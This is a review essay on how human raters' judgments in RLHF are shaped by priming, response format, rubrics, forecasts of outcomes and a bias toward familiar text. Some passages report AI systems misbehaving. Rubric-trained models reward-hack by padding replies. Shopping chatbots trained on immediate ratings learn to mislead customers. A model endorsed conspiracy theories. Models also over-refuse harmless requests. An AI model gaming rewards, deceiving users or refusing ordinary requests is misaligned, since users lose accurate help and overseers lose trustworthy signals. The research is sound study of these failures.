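Answers can change even when the question and guidelines stay the same. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale from not harmful to clearly harmful. Before rating, 60 of them read a short story about a public dispute and discussed their own connection to the topic with an AI model. The model turned the conversation into a first-person account, which they could consult while rating. The other 44 went straight to the ratings.

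The average harm rating was 2.78 without the conversation and 3.12 after it, and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5% to 17.3%. In a subsample of 240 written explanations of the ratings, the share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%, while the share that drew on the rater's own experience, group or knowledge of similar rhetoric rose from 21% to 51%.

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have guessed the researchers hoped they would find harm. Their main evidence against this is that agreement fell (Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ, went from 0.11 to 0.07), whereas they would expect people following the same hint to agree more. But if some participants took the hint and others ignored it, the average would rise and agreement would still fall. The comparison group also had no conversation, so ten extra minutes of thinking about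 the topic might have had the same effect as recalling personal experience.

The effect varied by topic. Harm ratings for posts about religion rose from 2.53 to 3.33, while those for posts about gender barely changed on average but became more varied. Munir and colleagues wrote the posts so that a reader's background would matter, and they describe their effect sizes as an upper bound. Still, the result complicates any plan to get neutral facts from raters. The conversation significantly changed harm ratings, but recruiting people with relevant experience did not, so a rater's answer may depend more on what she has just been thinking about than on her background.

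### One reply at a time or two side by side

The response format matters too. RLHF usually has raters choose between two replies, on the assumption that people compare more reliably than they score. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this assumption with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of replies from Bai and colleagues' dataset. Each student rated individual replies from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same replies in pairs. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

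Students agreed with each other about equally in both formats, with κ close to 0.4 for which reply was better, but the labels differed between formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out each student's preferred reply from her single ratings, and it matched her direct choice 60% of the time, counting ties as an answer. Two different students making direct choices matched 59% of the time. After correcting for chance, a student agreed with herself somewhat better than with a classmate (a κ of 0.50 against 0.40). The size of the preference correlated at 0.55 across formats.

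Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. Their data can't confirm this, because they did not ask anyone the same question twice in the same format. If students repeating the pairwise task had given the same answer only 65% of the time, most of the difference between formats would be ordinary inconsistency. Raters also strongly disagreed on mostly different pairs in each format, but each pair had only two raters, so a single careless answer could make an easy pair look ambiguous.

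Whether raters see one reply or two could plausibly change which judgment they make. A rater who sees a single reply about back pain may compare it with a standard, such as what a doctor ought to say, while one who sees two replies may focus on how they differ, perhaps in length or warmth. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same open question in both formats, followed by questions about facts, other users and rules.

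### Rewards built from rules

Companies now use the method that Balagopalan and colleagues criticised to train language models, usually with an AI model answering the factual questions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI developed an early version, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, to avoid the personal assumptions that raters rely on when instructions are vague. In one of their experiments, some raters ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline, which would not help anyone in another country.

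Mu and colleagues broke their policy into yes-or-no propositions about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. Rules then stated which combinations were ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request, and these classes became features as well. The total reward for a reply c to a prompt p was

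$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness, φ_i are the features and w_i are their weights. The team fitted the weights to synthetic replies that the policy had already put in order, so the weights represent OpenAI's priorities and not a group of raters' verdicts. Human labelling shrank to 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the questions.

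On a score that combines safety with usefulness, the resulting model reached 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings. Much of the advantage came from refusing fewer harmless requests, so in this case the human labels had produced the stricter model. This shows that building a judgment from factual checks does not always make it stricter. It doesn't contradict Balagopalan and colleagues, who compared verdicts on the same items under one rule.

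### Rubrics as rewards

By 2025 researchers were extending the idea from safety to quality in general. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, with a weight for each. In the version by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria with the help of a reference answer, and another model checks the reply against them. With weight w_j for criterion j, and c_j equal to 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

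$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An invented rubric for the question about back pain shows how much depends on these numbers:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against a routine scan | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Lists the signs that call for urgent care | 1.0 | No | Yes |
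| Explains that most such pain settles within weeks | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Responds kindly to the user's worry | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.57 | 0.43 |

If the rubric's writer changes the third criterion from important to optional, both replies score 0.50. The four checks are close to factual, and nearly all of the judgment about what a good reply should do goes into choosing the criteria and their weights.

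Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the rubric to the judging model and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall. They found fixed sums easier to interpret but brittle. On a benchmark of medical conversations, a model trained on these single ratings scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% when the judge saw only a reference answer and 23.9% when it saw neither a reference answer nor a rubric. The benchmark uses rubrics written by doctors, which may favour a model trained on rubrics.

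The method has since spread. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubric rewards for open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer. It also describes using them alongside automatic checks in fields such as mathematics, where a rubric can penalise bad reasoning behind a correct result.

### Whether the parts add up to the verdict

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that normative judgment is holistic and does not divide neatly into facts and a rule. Research on rubrics tests this claim more broadly, though most of it concerns quality rather than rule violations.

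The clearest support comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which generated legal documents at three levels of quality for 30 realistic tasks. Practising lawyers from the same pool scored some documents against detailed rubrics and compared others in pairs. The ranking from pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended ranking, compared with only 0.15 for the ranking from rubric scores. The gap was much narrower for individual judgments, with 67% correct for comparisons and 54% for rubric scores. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring. However, the intended ranking came from the prompts used to generate the documents, and the rubrics may not have covered what those prompts changed.

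*SpeechCritic* (2026) provides a counter-example from speech. It predicted the majority's overall choice with 93% accuracy by adding up raters' votes on five separate qualities of a recording. Fitting a separate weight to each quality did not improve accuracy. The benchmark left out recordings without a clear overall majority, which makes prediction easier. Raters may also have kept their separate answers consistent with their general impression (a halo effect).

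The quality of a rubric seems to matter more than the decision to use one. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judging 100 pairs of replies were 92% accurate with human-written rubrics and 61% with model-written ones. For automatic judges, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that splitting a rubric into parts helped on one complex essay task but reduced agreement with people on a test of instruction-following, possibly because counting yeses ignored how much each part mattered. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested four AI judges on whether a reference text supported an answer. On one dataset, a single overall judgment was 7 to 16 points more accurate than checking claim by claim, mostly because of partly supported answers. On another, checking claim by claim did at least as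 well.

### Harsh rules and lenient rubrics

Rubric rewards have mostly failed by scoring replies too highly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, using rubrics and an accurate AI grader. Three leading models then compared its replies from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

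Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded a reply for containing something, and less than 9% depended on the reply having no faults or on checking that its claims were true. A model can earn most of that reward by writing more. The evidence is correlational, and AI judges, not people, gave the overall verdicts.

A tendency to say yes may be common to these results and those of Balagopalan and colleagues, whose participants said yes more readily when asked about a feature in isolation. All five AI graders that Mahmoud and colleagues considered wrongly accepted criteria more often than they wrongly rejected them, and one weak grader wrongly accepted 37% of medical criteria. This tendency makes results harsher under a code of conduct, where a yes counts against the item, and more lenient under most rubrics, where a yes counts in the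 reply's favour. The way the answers are combined can amplify the effect. If a single fault were enough to fail a reply, 20 checks with independent 10% error rates would fail 88% of faultless replies, whereas under a weighted average each error changes the score only slightly.

Severity also depends on the grader. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), AI judges gave very different rewards to a response that plainly contradicted an essential criterion, so the criterion's explicit wording did not settle how strictly to apply it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges applied absolute descriptions such as "Entirely accurate" more strictly than human raters on one dataset and, in some cases, more leniently on another. A single correction for severity would therefore not work on every dataset.

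The case for explicit rules is that people can inspect them. Anyone who reads the rubric for back pain can object to the weight it gives to kindness, which a preference label doesn't reveal. When a policy changes, a company can edit a proposition instead of collecting new ratings. Röttger and colleagues make a similar argument for written guidelines, which outsiders can read and challenge. But the severity of such a system also depends on how readily the raters or graders say yes, and people can't learn that from reading the rule. Several of the supposed facts also contain judgments, such as whether a dog is "not well groomed" or a refusal is "judgmental", and Balagopalan and colleagues warn of a false promise of objectivity.

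A company can keep the explicit rule and still measure how harsh it is by asking a separate group for direct verdicts on a sample of the same items. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend such a test set as the simplest precaution. If the rule is harsher than these raters, the company can either keep it or fit its weights to their verdicts, much as Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to a ranking taken from policy. New weights can correct a rule that is too strict or too lenient overall, but they can't make up for a fault that no item on the list mentions. The replies of the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained became worse mainly in ways that their rubrics hardly covered.

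## Experiments in which raters must forecast what happens next

Rubrics miss some faults because they appear only after the user acts on the reply. A rater comparing the two replies about back pain must guess whether the user will overlook a warning sign, pay for a needless scan or recover at home. If she guesses wrong, the form records her mistake as a preference. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers still rely heavily on immediate judgments of this kind. Researchers have tried correcting the rater's forecast, replacing it with a simulated outcome, and teaching her how much weight to give it.

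### What the rater thinks the agent can do

Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland, and a clip shows it driving the cliff road without trouble. The cliff road is better if the car always drives that well, but if it sometimes swerves, it should go inland. A rater's choice between the roads therefore depends on how well she expects the car to drive after training.

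Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, turned this idea into a preference model. It resembles cumulative advantage, but the rater assumes that the agent will behave as she expects it to, which may be far from perfectly. If b is the behaviour she expects, her score for a clip is

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left[Q^{b}(s_t,a_t) - V^{b}(s_t)\right]$$

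Here $V^b$ is the total reward she expects from a state, $Q^b$ is the total she expects if the agent first takes the action in the clip, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of each choice.

Dandekar and colleagues consider a rater's belief ideal if its labels produce the best agent that training can achieve with the clips available. The rater should assume perfect play when error-free labels are unlimited and the agent can learn any behaviour, but that assumption can do harm when labels are few or the agent is limited.

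Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the harm. Let δ be the gap between the rater's estimate of one action's value and the ideal estimate, and let J be the total reward the trained agent can expect. Then

$$J_{\text{rater}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

If δ is 2, the loss from her mistake is at most 20 when γ is 0.9 and at most 200 when γ is 0.99. This bound is loose because it allows for an agent that spends all its time in the state the rater misjudged. A refined version multiplies the bound by the share of time the agent spends there, with later time discounted. A share of 5% reduces the bound of 20 to 1.

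The proof assumes single-step clips, choices without random error, and an agent that learns each state separately and follows every label. In a neural network, a mistaken label about one state can change behaviour in others, which the bound doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that the ideal belief gives the true value of each action for the resulting agent, but the definition of that belief doesn't guarantee this. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which mistakes matter most (those about situations the agent often meets) than for estimating an actual loss.

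### Simulated raters and a clumsy agent

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 49 squares with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, to represent any limit on its abilities. Simulated raters chose between clips based on what they assumed this share to be, whether or not they were right. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

| Random moves the rater assumes | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
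|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

In three of the four columns, agents scored highest when raters had the correct belief. When raters underestimated how often the two most error-prone agents moved at random, those agents learned to walk beside the cliffs and often fell off. The exception was the agent that made 10% random moves. It earned 3.11 when raters assumed it made none and only 1.47 when they had the correct figure, a difference much too large to be noise in the averages.

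Returns also didn't fall steadily as beliefs became less accurate. Raters who assumed 10% produced the worst results for both of the clumsiest agents, even though raters who assumed perfect play were further from the truth. Something about this grid or the learning algorithm may have penalised the 10% belief. The table shows that assuming perfect play can hurt a clumsy agent, but not that a more accurate belief always helps.

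### Priming people with driving videos

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their labels. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time by doing something that would be dangerous if done badly, such as overtaking a slow vehicle, while the other drove more cautiously. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve a self-driving car.

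After attention checks, 146 participants remained, and the researchers randomly removed a few to leave 46 in each group. They kept only answers given with extremely high confidence and averaged them for each participant. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if there are no ties, a random participant from the crash group will be more cautious than one from the safe-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.23 for the crash and 0.85 for safe driving).

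This is reasonable evidence that what raters see a system do beforehand can change their labels. It is weaker evidence that beliefs about the system's abilities caused the change, since a crash might also make people value safety more by reminding them how bad crashes are. The researchers asked the primed groups which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the comments of those who had seen the crash as showing less confidence in the car's safety. But those participants would probably have mentioned the crash whatever they expected of the car in future. Showing some people the same crash by a different car would help distinguish the two explanations.

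Keeping only confident answers creates another problem, because the videos came first and could have affected which answers people felt sure about. The averages for different groups may then come from different pairs of clips. Analyzing all the answers would be a useful check. The study also didn't train a car on the labels or compare anyone's beliefs with how the car would drive after training, so it doesn't show how wrong ordinary raters' forecasts are.

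### Rating a shop assistant before and after the purchase

With the car, the rater forecasts what the agent can do, and the agent does nothing to influence that forecast. A chatbot can influence the forecast directly, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gives it an incentive to raise users' hopes.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one in stock has a 30% chance of having it. The television is worth 1 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot tells her the true odds, she leaves without buying. If it assures her that the television has 8K, she expects a value of 1 and buys it, although the purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If she rates the conversation straight away, the lie scores 1 and the truth scores 0. If she rates it after opening the box, the lie scores −0.4 on average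 and the truth still scores 0. Unlike the rater in Lang and colleagues' example of hidden error messages, she saw everything the chatbot did and was wrong only about how the purchase would turn out.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what happens after the customer decides, and the evaluator sees the simulation before giving a rating. The chatbot can still talk the customer into buying the television. But if the simulator isn't given the conversation, the chatbot's promises have no effect on whether the simulated television has 8K, so overselling no longer earns the chatbot a better rating.

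They tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model acted as the customer, simulated what happened next and gave the ratings, so the training used no human ratings. In the shop, they measured true utility as −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable product, with a lower score if a cheaper product would also have been suitable. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18.

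Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each participant received a requirement, asked questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
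|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no real difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

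These are large effects on real people, but hindsight was easy in the shop setting. The experimenters chose what each customer needed, and one fact settled whether the product was suitable. It is much harder to tell how advice about a career or a sore back turned out. The chatbot that helped people more was also trained on a model's hindsight, so the study doesn't show that people's own hindsight ratings would train a good one. Liang and colleagues compared the judge with human majorities in ten scenarios, and the two agreed every time. But ten scenarios are too few to rule out a less reliable judge, since one that agreed with people only 80% of the time would match all ten about one time in nine.

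Hindsight also doesn't help when the customer never learns about a better option. In one failure case from Liang and colleagues, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommends a suitable one for $950 and doesn't mention another for $770. The simulated outcome covers only the machine she bought, so she has no reason to rate the chatbot lower. Showing evaluators the facts about every product would fix this in a shop, but most advice has no complete list of options to show them.

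### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors are fairly harmless because the chatbot's words can't influence them. In one experiment that supports this, the smaller model behind the chatbot also served as the simulator. It predicted outcomes less accurately, but true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

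The argument works for errors that are random or unrelated to the advice, but it fails when the simulator is wrong about a whole class of actions. If a simulator wrongly predicts that early scans usually find the cause of back pain, every reply that suggests a scan will lead to a happy simulated patient. Training will then teach the chatbot to suggest scans, even if the chatbot has no influence over the simulator. The simulator makes the same error as a rater who believes in early scans, and makes it more consistently than a group of raters would.

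*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write machine-learning programs and must choose which one to run. It gives an example in which a predictor always picks the worse of two programs. Each program's log contains one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries. The better program succeeds 80% of the time, but its other entries are positive only 10% of the time. The worse program succeeds 30% of the time, and its other entries are positive 90% of the time. A predictor that must describe each whole log with a single rate gives the better program about 0.16 and the worse one about 0.85, because that rate mostly reflects the irrelevant entries.

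Lee and colleagues also show that the possible error grows with the number of stages in a simulation. With an error of up to 2% at each stage, the estimated value can be wrong by as much as 40% of the reward range after 20 stages. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings approach the ideal as the rater sees further into the future, but their theorem doesn't address whether what she sees is accurate. Hindsight training therefore involves a tradeoff, because a short simulation leaves out late consequences and a long one has more room for mistakes.

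A simulated outcome also adds no evidence unless the simulator has information the rater lacks. In the shop, that information was the product details hidden from the customer. For the user with back pain, a simulator would have only the few sentences the rater has read, plus any medical information it has. That could help a rater who knows less medicine, but it can't reveal what is wrong with this user's back.

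A single outcome can mislead even if the simulator is accurate, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. A rater who sees one simulated patient with a rare tumour may reject the reply that advised against a scan. Averaging over many simulations would solve this if the simulator gets the frequencies right.

Companies can avoid these problems by using real outcomes where they can get them. Lee and colleagues trained a model on the results of 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run, and it picked the better program in 79% of new pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose AI judges. For everyday chatbot use there is only a small pilot, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a browser extension asked eight people to rate their conversations with chatbots, then asked again when a related email arrived. They rated 71 conversations twice,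 about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed in 40 of these, falling in 32. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy before a colleague explained that the policy no longer applied.

Of the five measures, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), which could easily be chance with so many tests on so few people. An email was also not proof that anyone had followed the advice. Being asked twice may make people more critical, and one participant said the repeated questions had made her warier of the chatbot's praise.

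Users don't always change their minds after experiencing the consequences, either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that some people sent messages the model had drafted and regretted it at once. But most of those who acted on conspiracy theories the model had endorsed kept believing them, even after losing money or relationships, so their hindsight ratings would have rewarded the model.

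When researchers can't wait for an outcome, they can at least ask raters explicitly to forecast it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had expert raters rank pieces of advice by their benefit over the next few months. The study shows how hard it is to word such instructions well. Raters had to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently, but also to consider motivation, and a rater who takes the first instruction literally must ignore the chance that the person gives up.

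### Teaching raters to follow a formula

A company can also keep the formula and change how raters choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people choose as the formula assumes they do. Participants learned the scoring of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses points for each move, collects coins and earns 50 points at its destination. They then compared short paths.

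The researchers steered raters towards one of three rules: partial return, which counts only the points within the clip; regret, cumulative advantage with the sign reversed; or change in expected return, a version of bootstrapped return that assumes perfect play after the clip. In a lottery, for example, a winning ticket ranks above a losing one under partial return, while buying either is a mistake under regret.

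Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three interventions: showing raters the relevant score for each clip, training them to calculate it, and changing only the question. The next table shows the share of labels that agreed with the target rule, and whether the reward learned from the labels led to near-optimal play more often than in the control group.

| Intervention | Target rule | Agreement without steering | Agreement with steering | Learned reward |
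|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Show the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Train raters | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Train raters | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
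| Change the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Change the question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Change the question, in a game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing the score worked well, but it requires knowing the true reward, which is what RLHF is meant to learn. Training worked in the game raters had practised, but in a new game it worked only for partial return, and raters who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved labels towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect.

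In the game with chance, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to make them think about where the vehicle ended up. The question moved the labels significantly towards regret instead. A company that changes its wording should therefore test the effect, even if the new wording's meaning seems obvious.

The one clear failure to learn a good reward occurred because nearly all the clips had three steps. If every step earned an extra point, both clips' totals would rise by three and no choice would change, so comparisons based on partial return can't show whether each step should be penalized or rewarded. A vehicle rewarded for every step may never finish its delivery. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included clips ending early at the destination, the learned rewards improved. Raters can therefore follow a formula faithfully and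 the learner can still end up with the wrong goal if the company gives them unsuitable pairs to compare.

The evidence is weaker than the number of labels suggests. The statistical tests treated the labels as independent, although each group outside the experiment that displayed scores had only nine or ten people, who labelled about 50 pairs each. The researchers also excluded many participants who had misunderstood the game, including 9 of the 19 people trained on partial return but only 1 of the 11 trained on regret. In two rows, the rewards improved but agreement with the rule did not, so some of those improvements may be luck.

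In every experiment that compared the two rules, the unsteered groups' choices fitted regret better than partial return. Raters apparently consider what happens after a clip ends without being asked to, which is why their forecasts matter.

### When informing becomes steering

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their values, but not the values themselves. Their experiments can't test this, because the researchers assigned raters the values along with the rules of the game. Still, the raters' agreement with the rules they were taught hints at a tension. Raters trained on partial return mostly applied that rule, but their average agreement with it was only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for raters trained on regret.

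The raters' role determines whether teaching them a rule is a fault. In Coyne's extension role, they stand in for the designers, so teaching them a rule is ordinary instruction. If the company wants evidence of what people prefer, teaching raters a rule spoils that evidence because their labels then reflect the company's rule. If the raters are supposed to have authority over the system, steering them takes that authority away.

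Telling raters about the system is easier to defend, since a rater who knows how the car drives can apply her own values more accurately. Dandekar and colleagues advise companies to tell raters about known limitations and to show them the current version of the agent as training proceeds. They consider it informative to show raters unfiltered examples of the agent's behaviour, but manipulative to show them examples chosen to hide its failures. By that standard, their own priming videos were manipulative, because they gave two groups opposite impressions of the same car, as the experiment required.

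Unfiltered examples are not enough when failures are rare. If a car crashes on one trip in 1,000, ten randomly chosen clips will show no crash 99% of the time, and most raters will conclude that it never crashes. Showing one crash and stating how often crashes happen would give raters a truer impression, even though the example is selected. The current agent may also be a poor guide to what the trained agent can do, which matters more for the labels. Raters who watch an early, clumsy version could become too cautious, and in the grid experiment excessive caution cut the perfect agent's return from 7.92 to as little as 1.71.

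An evaluator who reads a simulated outcome, such as a patient's recovery, will treat it as fact, so she should know that a model generated it and how often such simulations have been right. A company can also ask for her forecast before and after it gives her the information. If her forecast and preference both change, she has probably learned something, but if only her preference changes, the company may have told her which answer it wanted.

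## Signs of blending in collected preference data

Companies and universities hold large collections of preference labels, most of them answers to a single vague question. Researchers have found several patterns in these labels that judgments of quality alone would not produce, but each pattern has more than one possible explanation because nobody asked the raters what they had in mind.

### A preference for predictable text

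The pattern with the most developed theory is typicality bias, raters' tendency to favour familiar text. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, assume that the reward behind raters' choices has the form

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and r_true is how well the reply does its job. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two replies to the same prompt. The middle term represents typicality, using the probability π_ref that a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) gives the reply. The logarithm of this probability is close to zero for a very predictable reply and strongly negative for a surprising one. If the weight α is positive, raters tend to prefer the more predictable of two equally good replies.

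To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored each reply separately for overall helpfulness and correctness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to model which reply scored higher for helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Each had a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is not a credible explanation for the estimates being above zero.

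The effect is moderate. With the Llama model, a reply one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 times the odds of being rated more helpful, so it won about 59% of the time instead of 50%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

### Real merits that make text predictable

Matching replies on correctness controls for only one of the qualities that make a reply good. A base model also gives low probability to replies that ignore the question, break off halfway, contradict themselves or contain garbled grammar. Raters have good reason to mark down all of these flaws, and two replies with the same correctness score can differ in any of them. Some of α therefore probably reflects clarity and relevance.

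Length could also contribute. The average probability per word often rises through a text, because the earlier sentences make the later ones easier to predict. If raters like longer replies, leaving length out of the analysis could make that preference look like a preference for typicality. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers could check how far α falls when they control for these scores.

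The control for correctness may push the estimate the other way, because the correctness scores come from raters, and psychologists have found that people judge easily read text to be truer. If familiar wording raises correctness scores too, then when two replies have equal scores, the more typical one will tend to be slightly less accurate. Comparing their helpfulness scores would then understate the raters' bias toward typical replies.

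Zhang and colleagues also checked four datasets with five smaller base models. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often a base model gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Dataset | Who chose the better reply | Agreement across the five base models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
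| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI models | 58.8% to 61.7% |

The reported agreement is 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest figure is only 1.6 points above it, which is within the sampling error for 2,500 pairs. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so they can't show a human bias, and the dataset with the next most AI involvement has the highest agreement. The check also didn't control for quality. A base model trained on a lot of good writing should assign the better reply a higher probability more than half the time, even if raters have no typicality bias.

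An experiment would be more convincing than adding more controls. Researchers could write two versions of each reply with the same content, one in familiar wording and one in unusual but equally clear wording. They could then ask one group which version is better, another which is more accurate, and a third which they like more. Raters who found one version more accurate would be making an error, since the content is the same. If they liked one version more, that might just reflect their taste, which a company that wants to please its users would want to know about.

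A sincere preference for the familiar can still do harm when every label follows it. A rater comparing two jokes about coffee may choose the well-known one, but her choice can't express a wish that a million users not all receive the same joke. Pairwise labels don't record variety because it is a property of the whole set of replies.

### How a small bias could narrow a model's replies

Models trained on preferences often give nearly the same reply again and again, a problem called mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues derive it from typicality bias. RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes

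$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving. Writing the KL term out as an average turns the whole expression into

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

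This is largest when π is proportional to the denominator. The best model therefore multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Now put in the reward with typicality bias. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

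The last factor is the same for equally good replies, so it cancels. This leaves the starting distribution raised to a power above 1, which shifts probability from less likely replies to more likely ones.

Suppose the starting model gives one reply 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 5.7 = 6.7. The odds go from 1.5 to

$$1.5^{6.7} \approx 15.1$$

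so the replies move to about 94% and 6%. If α were zero, they would stay at 60% and 40%.

The fitted α does not belong in this formula, however. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, while the estimate of 0.57 comes from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). For replies of T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent should be

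$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta T}$$

This makes a large difference for anything longer than a few words.

| Length of both replies | Exponent | Share of the likelier reply, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.70 | 94% |
| 10 tokens | 1.57 | 65% |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 61% |
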